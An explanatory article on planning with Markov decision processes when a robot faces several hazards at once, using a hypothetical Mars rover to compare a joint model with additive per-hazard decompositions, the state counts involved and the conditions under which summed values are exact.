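# Planning for Several Hazards at Once: How Joint Models Grow and What Additive Decompositions Save and Lose

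## Markov decision processes and how they represent hazards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision-maker picks an action, chance partly determines what happens next, and some outcomes are better than others. Richard Bellman and other mathematicians began to study such models in the 1950s, and engineers have since applied them to office robots, aircraft and planetary rovers.

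Many of these machines face several hazards at once, where a hazard is one source of harm that the planner has to manage. A rover on Mars can overheat its battery, wear out its wheels, lose power to dust and drop out of radio contact, and a single drive may affect all four. The direct approach puts every hazard into one MDP, so the number of states multiplies with each added hazard. A common alternative gives each hazard its own small MDP and then combines the results, often by adding them. This saves a lot of computation but can miss cases where one hazard makes another worse.

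### The parts of the model

A state is a description of the system at one moment. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches mail. If the state includes only the robot's location (one of five rooms) and whether mail is waiting, there are ten possible states. The Markov assumption requires the state to include everything about the past that helps to predict the next step. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller can add relevant history to the state. For example, if it matters how long the mail has been waiting, the state can include the waiting time, though this increases the number of states.

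An action is a choice available to the decision-maker. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $R(s,a)$ measures the immediate benefit of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a negative reward is a penalty. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight, so the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ have a total value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$.

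Boutilier and colleagues point out that discounting suits a process that may stop at any step with probability $1-\gamma$, such as a robot that can break down. The choice of $\gamma$ strongly affects how much a distant hazard counts. A loss of 1,000 that is 200 steps ahead counts as about 134 today if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and about 0.04 if $\gamma$ is 0.95. Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016), in *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences*, object to discounting in safety-critical planning partly for this reason, and add that nobody offers guidance on how to set $\gamma$.

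A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under that policy. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s').$$

The textbook chapter *Exact Solution Methods* uses the term "Q-value" only when the best available choices follow the first action. The wider definition, which allows any policy as long as it is stated, is worth keeping when there are several models. Under the narrower one, a Q-value from a model of wheel damage alone assumes that the rover will then act only to spare its wheels, which the actual rover will not do.

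The best achievable value function, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

A state's value is the immediate reward of its best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. For example, suppose a rover with moderately worn wheels can drive east over sharp gravel or north around it, each drive has a reward of −1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. East leads to a state worth −20 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the gravel damages a wheel and the next state is worth −50. The Q-value of east is then −1 + 0.99 × (0.9 × −20 + 0.1 × −50) = −23.77. North always leads to a state worth −22, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.99 × −22 = −22.78. North is the better action, even though east will most likely lead to a better state (−20 rather than −22).

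The next states' values in that sum were given, but in practice a planner has to compute them. The standard method is value iteration. It starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the current guesses for the next states. Repeated sweeps through all the states converge to $V^*$. If the largest change in a sweep is $\delta$, the new values are within $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, which is $99\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Because each sweep updates every state, whether the method is usable depends largely on the number of states.

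### How a hazard enters the model

Since these definitions don't include danger, a modeller represents a hazard by adding variables that describe it, transition probabilities for those variables, and a penalty for their bad values.

In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for the hazard of hitting another aircraft. A full description of both aircraft takes 26 continuous quantities, far too many to divide into bins, so they kept five: the horizontal and vertical distance to the intruder, the closing speed, and the vertical speed of each aircraft. Dividing each quantity into three to ten bins and adding a few states for the start and end of an encounter gave 6,768 states. The actions were 17 vertical accelerations. For the dynamics, they treated the intruder's accelerations as random draws, as if its pilot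 had not noticed the other aircraft. Collisions and intrusions into the protected airspace around the aircraft each carried a penalty of 1,000, and climbing or descending carried a small one.

Only the relative size of those costs affects the policy, but the effect is large. Temizer and colleagues varied the maximum penalty for vertical speed and ran each resulting policy through 15,000 simulated encounters. At a penalty of 0.1, near-collisions fell to less than a thousandth of their rate without any avoidance system, and the aircraft's mean vertical speed was about 14 feet per second. At a penalty of 30, the aircraft hardly manoeuvred, and near-collisions fell only to 43 per cent of the rate without a system. The hazard, its variables and its dynamics were the same in both cases. Setting the costs in an MDP therefore means deciding how much safety to trade for other goals, and if the costs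 of two hazards are carelessly scaled, even an exact solution of the model will be a poor plan.

Hazards also change for reasons other than the decision-maker's actions. Boutilier and colleagues call such changes exogenous events. In their office example, mail arrives with probability 0.2 per step wherever the robot is, and they include this chance in the transition probabilities of every action. Dust settling on a solar panel can be modeled the same way.

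Other hazards depend on the action. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, modelled a solar-powered lunar rover that suffers random faults as it drives. A drive of length $\rho$ passes without a fault with probability $e^{-\alpha\rho}$, where $\alpha$ is the average number of faults per unit of distance, and a rover that stays put has no faults. At one fault per five kilometres, a 20-metre drive carries a risk of about 0.4 per cent. A fault only delays the rover, which is harmless in sunlight but can be fatal in shadow, where the rover may miss its last chance to recharge. Lamarre and colleagues maximise the number of sites visited while holding the probability of failure under a fixed bound. This differs from a plain MDP, where every harm, including the loss of the rover, is a penalty in the reward.

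### A rover with four hazards

The example used from here on is a made-up rover with round numbers. It moves on a map of 400 cells, 20 by 20, and has five actions: drive to one of the four neighbouring cells, or stay. Work of this kind often uses map squares as states. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), for instance, has an experiment on Martian terrain with one state for each 20-by-20-metre square. The rover earns a reward for reaching sites of scientific interest, and four hazards threaten it.

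| Hazard | Levels | What changes the level | What the cost stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery temperature | 10 | Sun or shade in the cell, heat from driving | Damage at the hot and cold extremes |
| Wheel damage | 8 | Driving over rough ground | Slower driving, and at the worst level a stranded rover |
| Dust on the solar panels | 6 | Wind and loose soil in the cell | Lost power |
| Radio link quality | 12 | Terrain that blocks the signal | Lost commands and data |

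The choice of hazards is realistic. Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, name soil, dust on the panels and ambient temperature, along with wheel slippage, among the things that make a rover's day unpredictable. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014) has a similar list that includes battery charge and component wear. Bresina and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1997 Mars Pathfinder rover was idle for between 40 and 75 per cent of its time because its plans had failed. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe software now on NASA's Perseverance rover that makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy.

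The example simplifies two things that a real mission would have to handle. First, temperature and dust vary continuously, so ten or six levels are a coarse approximation. Bresina and colleagues stress that most of a rover's uncertainty concerns continuous quantities. Second, an MDP assumes that the planner knows the current state exactly. If sensors are noisy, the right model is a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve.

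### One joint model or four hazard models

The joint model is a single MDP with state $(x, h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, where $x$ is the rover's cell and $h_1, \dots, h_4$ are the levels of the four hazards. Its reward is the reward for the scientific task minus the penalties for the hazards. A policy for the joint model can respond to combinations of hazard levels. For example, it can send the rover across open ground when the battery is cool and the wheels are sound, but keep it back when only one of these is true.

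Each hazard model keeps the cell and one hazard, $(x, h_i)$. The four models have the same map and the same five actions. Each also has the penalty for its own hazard and a share of the task reward, which is divided so that no part counts twice. All four must include the cell because position is a core variable, one on which every hazard depends. Without the cell, the radio model could not represent that driving behind a hill cuts the link.

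A model of one hazard leaves out the state of the other three. If a damaged wheel makes the motors work harder and so heats the battery, the joint model can hold a separate heating probability for each level of wheel damage. The battery model has no wheel variable, so its builder must choose one probability for all levels, perhaps an average or the worst case.

Eastwood and colleagues give reasons for splitting besides computation. They keep a general model of the whole process and derive a separate risk model for each hazard by merging states that do not differ with respect to that hazard. They argue that a single combined model can hide important safety details and is so complex that a planner could update it only approximately, whereas it can update a small risk model exactly. This helps most with rare failures. A planner that explores the future by random simulation might need a hundred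 thousand runs or more to encounter such a failure once, while a risk model gives its probability directly. Their risk models contain no actions and only measure danger, but the rover's hazard models include actions, so each can rank all five actions.

### Two senses of "additive"

The word "additive" gets attached to this kind of splitting in two senses, and they are easy to run together.

The state counts of the four hazard models add up to 14,400, whereas the joint model multiplies them to about 2.3 million. This difference depends only on those counts, so it holds however the hazards affect one another.

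The other is about value. An additive value function is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few variables, here

$$V(x, h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4) = V_1(x,h_1) + V_2(x,h_2) + V_3(x,h_3) + V_4(x,h_4).$$

Whether the joint model's value function has this form depends on the rover and on Mars, and it may well not. (Boutilier and colleagues also call a value function additive when it sums rewards over time steps. Every model here does that, and it implies nothing about hazards.)

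The value equation is exact if the costs add, the hazards don't affect the rover's movement, the rover follows a fixed policy that depends only on its cell, and each hazard changes in a way that depends only on the rover's cell, the rover's action and that hazard's own level. The joint value then splits exactly into four terms, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

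But a policy that ignores the hazards is of little use, and once the rover can respond to them, the equation can fail even if the other conditions still hold. Suppose one drive remains, either to a ridge or into a hollow. Going to the ridge carries a penalty of 6 if the dust is bad, and going into the hollow carries a penalty of 8 if the radio link is weak. With neither problem or only one, the rover can avoid any penalty, so the best achievable value is 0. With both, it takes the smaller penalty, for a value of −6. No dust term and radio term can add up to these four values, because the three zeros would force the fourth value to be 0 as well. The equation fails because the two hazards favor different destinations, even though neither affects the other's level or penalty.

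When one part of a system affects another, adding up separate values for the parts can give the wrong total even under a fixed policy. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, study a ring of computers in which a working machine stays up for another step with probability 0.95 if its upstream neighbour is working, and 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. The total reward is the sum of a fixed amount for each working machine. This is a factored MDP, meaning one that gives its transition probabilities variable by variable. Each machine's next state depends only on itself and one neighbour, but its prospects two steps ahead also depend on its neighbour's neighbour, and over enough steps they depend on the whole ring. Guestrin and colleagues point out that a compact model does not guarantee a compact value function, even in trivial factored MDPs.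 They still use sums of terms that each involve only a few variables, on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states, but these are approximations, so they have to fit the weights and bound the error.

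## Counting the states of a joint model

A joint model needs a separate value for every combination of hazard levels, because the best action can differ between any two combinations. If the hazards are a hot battery and worn wheels, the planner has to store a value for each pairing of battery heat and wheel wear in each cell of the map.

Each hazard added to a joint model multiplies the number of states. The rover's map has 400 cells. Any of the ten battery temperatures can occur in any cell, so adding temperature splits each cell into ten states, for a total of 4,000. Wheel damage then splits each of those states into eight, and each of the other two hazards splits the resulting states further.

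| Variable added | Levels | Joint model so far | Separate hazard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 400 | 400 | (in all four) |
| Battery temperature | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wheel damage | 8 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Dust | 6 | 192,000 | 2,400 |
| Radio link | 12 | 2,304,000 | 4,800 |

The four hazard models have 14,400 states in total, and the joint model has 160 times as many. Most of the difference comes from the radio link (last row), which adds 4,800 states to the separate models' total and more than 2.1 million to the joint model.

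Transition tables grow faster still, because a full table has an entry for each action and each pair of states. With five actions, the joint model needs $5 \times 2{,}304{,}000^2$, or about $2.65 \times 10^{13}$ entries, against $2.75 \times 10^8$ for the four hazard models together. Nobody would store the full table, because real tables are sparse, meaning that almost all their entries are zero, since a rover can't cross the map in one step. Suppose that a drive always reaches the intended cell, and that each hazard level can only rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. Each state and action then has at most $3^4 = 81$ possible successors, and the joint table shrinks to about $9.3 \times 10^8$ entries. The hazard models, with three successors each, need 216,000. The joint table is still about 4,300 times as large as the hazard tables combined, though this gap is much narrower than the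 one between the full tables.

In general, if the core variables have $m$ combinations and there are $n$ hazards with $k$ levels each, the sizes are

$$\text{joint model: } m k^n \qquad\qquad \text{hazard models: } n m k.$$

For $n$ hazards with $k$ levels each, an additive decomposition reduces the number of states by a factor of $k^{n-1}/n$. With ten levels per hazard, the factor is 5 for two hazards, 250 for four and 1.25 million for eight. For two yes-or-no hazards the factor is 1, so there is no saving.

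Each hazard model includes its own copy of the core. The core size $m$ cancels in the ratio, so a finer map doesn't change the factor of 160. It does enlarge every model, and with a large enough core even a one-hazard model is too big to solve. The ratio falls when a variable has to move from a hazard into the core. If battery temperature affected the wheels, the dust and the radio, the other three models would all have to include it. They would have 4,000 × (8 + 6 + 12) = 104,000 states in total, and the saving would drop from a factor of 160 to 22.

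### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calculates its effect on computing time at a billion operations per second. One example is a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, which divides the engine's mileage into 175 bins. For one bus, a sweep of value iteration takes 61 microseconds. For three buses, the joint model has 5.4 million states and a sweep takes three days. For five buses, a sweep takes 27 million years, and storing the values alone takes 1.3 terabytes.

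Those times assume full transition tables, so they overstate how long a sparse model takes. The joint rover model would need about seven hours per sweep with a full table but needs about one second with the sparse one. Sparsity does not reduce the 1.3 terabytes, because every state needs a value no matter how few transitions lead out of it.

Engineers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems ran into this limit in practice. In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* (2011), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos described an encounter between two aircraft with seven variables: four for vertical motion and the advice to the pilot, and three for horizontal motion. The joint model would have had about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ states, roughly as many as the five buses, and its table of costs would have taken more than a terabyte. They assumed that the advice,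 to climb or descend, has no effect on horizontal motion, which let them solve a vertical model of 213,000 states and a horizontal one of 730,000 separately. Each took less than two minutes on one processor core, and the results fitted into 500 megabytes.

For continuous variables, there is a proof that no cleverer grid removes the growth. Rawat reports the theorem, which Chow and Tsitsiklis published in 1989. It concerns deterministic algorithms that must find every state's value to within $\varepsilon$, on any problem with reasonably smooth rewards and dynamics. With $d_s$ state variables and $d_a$ action variables, such an algorithm must consult the model a number of times proportional to

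$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s + d_a},$$

and this is the easier case, in which the influence of the starting state fades at a fixed rate. With two state variables, one action variable, $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the expression comes to $10^{20}$. Simple uniform grids already achieve the exponent, so a planner that wants to do better has to exploit some special structure, give up the worst-case guarantee or use randomness.

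The number of samples needed also multiplies if the planner has to learn the transition probabilities from data. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that without any known structure, the lowest possible sample count grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs, which is 11.5 million for the joint rover model. If the dynamics split exactly into components, the count grows with the sum of the components' sizes, and the paper's sampling method can reduce this to the size of the largest component. For the rover's hazard models, the sum would be 72,000 and the largest size 24,000.

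### What makes the count larger or smaller

The count depends heavily on how the modeller describes each hazard. Doubling the number of levels for each of the four hazards doubles the size of the hazard models to 28,800 states, but multiplies the size of the joint model by 16, to about 37 million states.

Adding memory of past events to the state has a similar effect. If the risk to the battery depends on its temperature at the last three steps, the state has to hold three readings. These have 1,000 combinations instead of ten, so the joint model grows to 230 million states. A summary is often good enough and adds far fewer states. For example, a count of recent hot steps from 0 to 5 would multiply the number of states by only six.

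Hidden state makes the model grow even more. If the rover can't measure its wheel damage exactly, the planner has to work with a belief, a list of probabilities, one for each damage level. Even with every probability rounded to a multiple of one tenth, there are 19,448 possible beliefs about eight levels. The wheel model alone would grow from 3,200 states to 7.8 million, more than three times the size of the original joint model. Temizer and colleagues, who also planned for aircraft with imprecise sensors, note that exact methods for such problems generally scale poorly, and used approximate solvers instead.

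The count can also be smaller, because some combinations can never occur. Wheel damage is permanent, so a rover at the fourth of eight damage levels can't return to the first three, and its planner can drop three-eighths of the states. The reduction is larger when one variable determines another. If terrain alone determined the quality of the radio link, each cell would have only one possible link quality, and the joint model would shrink to 192,000 states.

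Symmetry can remove a variable. The horizontal positions and velocities of two aircraft normally take four numbers to describe, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos needed only three, because only the relative geometry matters and it is the same whichever way the pair is facing. A fourth variable with as many bins as their angle variable would have raised the horizontal model from 730,000 states to about 53 million. A map with particular rocks and slopes has little symmetry of this kind.

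Merging levels is the most flexible method. The same aircraft model measures distance in 50-foot steps up to 1,000 feet and in 500-foot steps from there to 40,000 feet. This gives 99 distances instead of the 801 in a uniform 50-foot grid. Merging is harmless if the merged levels lead to much the same future, as they probably do for an intruder several miles away. But if a hazard has a sharp threshold, such as a battery that fails below a certain temperature, merging levels across the threshold would hide the danger.

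Most of these savings are one-off factors, and a few new hazards will cancel them.

### Short descriptions, hard problems

A modeller can describe a joint model without listing every state. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. That description is complete, but the explicit model has 1,024 states and a table of about ten million probabilities. A factored MDP formalizes this kind of short description. Boutilier and colleagues point out that it can be very compact when each action affects few variables.

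A short description of a model does not, in general, make planning fast. When a model lists its states explicitly, planning takes time polynomial in their number. For compact descriptions, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, summarise two earlier results about deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability. The general problem is EXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly rules out a fast general algorithm too. Littman and colleagues add that even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is hard, roughly as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

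These results leave open the possibility that a good policy is hard to find but short to write down. In 2002, Allender, Arora and colleagues ruled this out, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. They constructed factored MDPs whose state variables are the memory bits of a computer that is checking a proof. The computer generates random questions, the planner's actions are the answers, and the planner is rewarded only if the computer accepts. A small program that chose good answers could solve problems that, by the assumption, no small program can solve. The result holds even for policies that earn only a modest fraction of the best possible reward. Liberatore independently proved a similar result for exactly optimal policies.

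The construction is artificial, and hazards such as dust on a solar panel don't carry out computations like proof checking. Guestrin and colleagues' approximations handle some very large factored models, so a particular large model may well be tractable. But each variable in the construction depends on only a small, fixed number of others, and the reward depends on a single bit. A modeller therefore can't infer from simple local rules and additive rewards that the best policy will be simple.

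### Planners that do not list the states

So far we have assumed that the planner computes a value for every state. But a rover only needs an action for its current state, and some methods compute only that action. If these methods work well enough, there is less reason to split the hazards.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) proposed a method that needs only a simulator. From the current state, it draws $C$ random next states for each action, then repeats this from each sampled state to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. With $|A|$ actions, the running time is of order $(|A|\,C)^H$. This doesn't depend on the number of states, so a tenth hazard adds only the time needed to simulate it.

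The number of branches grows exponentially with the planning depth. With the rover's five actions and ten samples for each, looking four steps ahead produces 6.25 million branches, more than the joint model has states. Four steps is very short when $\gamma$ is 0.99, because losses hundreds of steps away still count. If rewards are at most 1 per step, so that values are at most 100, guaranteeing a value within 1 of optimal takes a depth of about 1,500 by Kearns and colleagues' formula. They also prove that some exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable for any planner that has only a simulator. In their example, the planner has to search a branching tree for a single reward at the end of one random path.

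Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, distributes its simulations less evenly. It simulates one future at a time, favouring actions that have done well so far and adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried. This usually lets it look much further ahead, but it can fail badly. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain of decisions in which each early exit gives a slightly smaller reward than the one before, while the best reward lies at the far end. The early results steer the search away from the right path, and the resulting loss can be doubly exponential in the length of the chain. This is a worst case, and a planner that never revisits a finished branch would avoid it. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such results don't explain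 why the method succeeds at Go with a limited number of simulations. Still, a rover could realistically face a safe route that looks unpromising for its first fifty steps.

More recent work gives better guarantees under narrower conditions. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove for two new variants that, in a tree of fixed depth, the error in the current state's value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, so halving it takes four times as many. For hidden states, *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) notes that earlier theory guaranteed convergence only as the number of simulations grows without limit, and proposes a corrected method with guarantees for a finite number.

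Trinh and colleagues' main concern is that tree search usually stores only averages. An action that always returns 5 then looks the same as one that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. An exact solution of an ordinary MDP is equally indifferent between the two, so this is a limit of the objective and not of sampling. What sampling adds is the difficulty of estimating rare outcomes. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the average cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes. To keep this average within $\varepsilon$ of its limit for $K$ kinds of cost, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their theorem requires

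$$N \ge \frac{4 \ln(2K/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)^2\, \varepsilon^2}$$

visits to each internal node of the tree. For four hazards, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.1, that is about 812,000 visits. Going from four hazards to eight adds only 14 per cent. Going from the worst 5 per cent to the worst 1 per cent multiplies the number by 25. A sampling planner thus copes easily with many hazards and struggles with rare ones, which is awkward when the rare ones are often the most serious.

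Another option is a neural network, which needs no table because it takes the full list of hazard levels as input and returns an estimated value. Rawat tested this on a simulated wind farm with a battery, starting with three state variables and adding more. Computing value tables with seven bins per variable took 37 seconds for three variables and 318 seconds for four, and did not finish within the ten-minute limit for five. A deep Q-network, which learns Q-values from simulated experience, trained in under a minute at every size. Its return was within one per cent of the tables' for three and four variables, and it continued to perform well at five and six. A third method, which added up values from one small table per variable, did two to three per cent worse than the full tables.

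This is encouraging for neural planners, but the test was easy. The added variables had no effect on the reward, so the network only had to learn to ignore them. Four hazards that need the same rover would be a harder test. A network also provides no bound on its error in states it rarely saw in training, and errors in value can lead to poor decisions. Rawat cites a theorem of Singh and Yee that if every value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the policy based on those values can lose up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. There are also limits on what a network can represent. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a broad class of MDPs, small constant-depth circuits can express the dynamics and rewards, while the optimal Q-values require constant-depth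 circuits of exponential size.

### When to solve the joint model outright

It makes sense to check whether the joint model is too large to solve directly before choosing any of these methods. The work in each sweep of value iteration depends on the number of nonzero transition entries, since a sweep uses each entry once. The joint rover model has about $9.3 \times 10^8$ entries, so a sweep takes about one second at a billion operations per second. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 690 sweeps reduce the initial error by a factor of a thousand, so a desktop computer can easily solve the four-hazard rover problem. Each additional hazard with ten levels and three successors per level multiplies the number of states by 10 and the work per sweep by 30.

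| Hazards | States in the joint model | One sweep | 690 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 million | 0.9 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 23 million | 28 seconds | 5 hours |
| 6 | 230 million | 14 minutes | 7 days |
| 7 | 2.3 billion | 7 hours | 200 days |

Seven separate hazard models would have 26,400 states in total, and all 690 sweeps would take less than a second. For this rover, then, splitting becomes worthwhile at about the fifth or sixth hazard, or sooner if the planner has to run on the rover's own, slower processor or start again whenever new images change the map. With fewer hazards, the joint solution is better because it accounts for every interaction in the model. Solving a small version jointly also helps someone who plans to split a larger model later, because they can compare the recombined answer with the exact one.

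## Checking whether the hazards can be separated

Splitting a joint model always makes it smaller, but the sum of the separate values is correct only if the hazards meet certain conditions. A modeller can test these conditions before solving anything by drawing which variables influence which over one time step, then checking whether the total reward is a sum of separate rewards for each hazard and which variables the policy responds to. This test assumes a fixed policy. Optimising each hazard model separately adds another source of error, which tends to make the sum too optimistic.

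### Drawing the influences

A dynamic Bayesian network is a graph of one time step. It has nodes for the action, each variable now and each variable at the next step. Each next-step variable has an incoming arrow from every node that its transition probabilities depend on. A factored MDP stores its transition probabilities in this form, with one table per next-step variable.

| Next-step variable | Arrows the rover example assumes | Further arrows a modeller should consider |
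|---|---|---|
| Cell | Cell, action | Wheel damage, if a stranded rover stays put; radio link, if commands get lost |
| Battery temperature | Cell, action, battery temperature | Wheel damage, if the motors work harder; dust, if the heater loses power |
| Wheel damage | Cell, action, wheel damage | None obvious |
| Dust | Cell, dust | None obvious |
| Radio link | Cell, radio link | Battery temperature, if a cold battery limits the transmitter |

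Each hazard model covers a group of variables (the cell, the action and one hazard level). If every arrow into these variables in the graph starts inside the group, nothing outside affects the group's future, and the hazard model predicts it exactly. With only the arrows in the middle column, all four groups meet this condition when considering the physics alone.

Some arrows in the last column cause more trouble than others. An arrow from wheel damage to battery temperature breaks only the battery model, which can be repaired by merging the two hazards into one model of 32,000 states. The total is then 39,200 states, still about 59 times smaller than the joint model. An arrow from wheel damage to the cell is worse because every group contains the cell. Wheel damage then becomes a core variable, and the total rises to 92,800 states. The rover example avoids this arrow by penalizing the worst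 wheel damage instead of stopping the rover. This keeps the graph simple, but a rover that should be stranded can keep driving in the model.

### Influences spread over time

As in the ring of computers, a graph with few arrows can still produce a value function that is not additive. On the rover, one hazard can influence another through the cell. Suppose wheel damage does affect the cell but has no arrow to battery temperature. The rover is in shade, and its policy is to drive into the sun. With damaged wheels, the drive fails half the time. If the rover is still in shade at the next step, a battery that was already cold suffers damage, with a penalty of 10, while a warm one is unharmed.

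Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 5 if the wheels are bad and the battery is cold, and 0 in the other three cases. As in the choice between the ridge and the hollow, a sum of one term for the wheels and one for the battery cannot produce three zeros and one nonzero value. Wheel damage affects the battery in two steps, through the cell.

Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, described the same problem but argued that the value function is often nearly additive, so a sum of small terms approximates it well. Their algorithm maintains such a sum by alternating a dynamic programming step, which can introduce new dependencies, with a projection back onto sums of the permitted form.

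Near-additivity is most plausible when influences take many steps to spread, since each step adds discounting and usually randomness. It is less plausible for the rover, because its hazards are all linked through the cell. An influence that enters the cell reaches every hazard one step later, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ two steps of discounting remove only about 2 per cent of its effect.

The short description is still useful for learning the model. With the arrow from wheel damage to battery temperature, the rover's hazard tables need about 640,000 nonzero entries, compared with 930 million in the joint table. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of such parameters, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. But the algorithm requires a separate method for approximate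 planning, which remains the hard part.

### Whether the rewards add

The reward must be a sum of terms that can each be computed within one hazard model. The rover's penalties add by construction, but real losses often overlap. Suppose a frozen battery prevents a day's work, worth 10, and so does a dead radio link. If both happen on the same day, the mission loses only one day. The rewards for neither failure, the battery alone, the radio alone and both are then 0, −10, −10 and −10, whereas adding separate penalties would give −20 for both.

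If the reward is the sum of a battery term and a radio term, the reward with both problems plus the reward with neither equals the sum of the two rewards with one problem each. Here the two sides are −10 and −20, a gap of 10, and the best additive approximation spreads this gap evenly, with an error of 2.5 in each of the four cases. Lu and colleagues bound the effect on the Q-values by $\Delta_R/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta_R$ is the largest error in the reward. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound is 50, or five lost days. It is this large because it allows for the maximum error at every step, forever.

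### Whether the policy ties the hazards together

The last step is to add an arrow to the action from every variable the policy responds to. If the policy depends only on the cell, the four groups stay closed. But if the rover stops driving in heavy dust, there is also an arrow from dust to the action, which belongs to every group. Wheel wear then depends on dust through the policy, even though dust has no physical effect on the wheels.

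To see the size of the effect, suppose the rover drives except when dust is at level 6, each step of driving incurs a wheel penalty of 1, and $\gamma = 0.95$. At each step, dust at level 5 rises to level 6 with probability 0.2 and drops to the lower levels with probability 0.17. It returns to level 5 with probability 0.02 from the lower levels and 0.4 from level 6. In the long run, dust is at level 5 for 10 per cent of steps and at level 6 for 5 per cent.

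The wheel model has no dust variable, so it uses an average probability of 0.021 that a driving rover stops at the next step. With this average, it gives a driving rover an expected discounted wear of 19.1. The correct figure is 19.4 when dust is low and 17.7 at dust level 5, where a stop is more likely. For a stopped rover, the wheel model gives 16.9 and the correct figure is 15.6. The hazards therefore fail the separability check, but the error never exceeds 1.5.

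### The exact condition

Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out exactly when a sum is correct. They consider several agents, each with its own state, action and reward, under a fixed joint policy. For two agents A and B, let $P$ be the transition matrix over all combinations of their states and actions. The policy is part of $P$, because it determines the next actions. The agents are separable if

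$$P = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1,$$

where each $P_A^{(j)}$ and $P_B^{(j)}$ is a transition matrix for one agent. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the two agents move independently, so their probabilities multiply. If no such expression exists, Chen and Peng call the agents entangled, by analogy with quantum physics.

Separable agents need not be independent. In Chen and Peng's example, a ride-hailing platform assigns each order to one of two drivers by a fair coin flip. One driver works exactly when the other is idle, so the platform couples them tightly. But the joint matrix is an equal mixture of two independent systems, one where A works and B idles and one where A idles and B works:

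$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_A^{\text{idle}} \otimes P_B^{\text{work}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_A^{\text{work}} \otimes P_B^{\text{idle}}.$$

The drivers are therefore separable, and the sum of their separate Q-values is exact. If the platform instead chose the driver closer to the passenger, A's chance of working would depend on where B was, and the drivers would in general be entangled.

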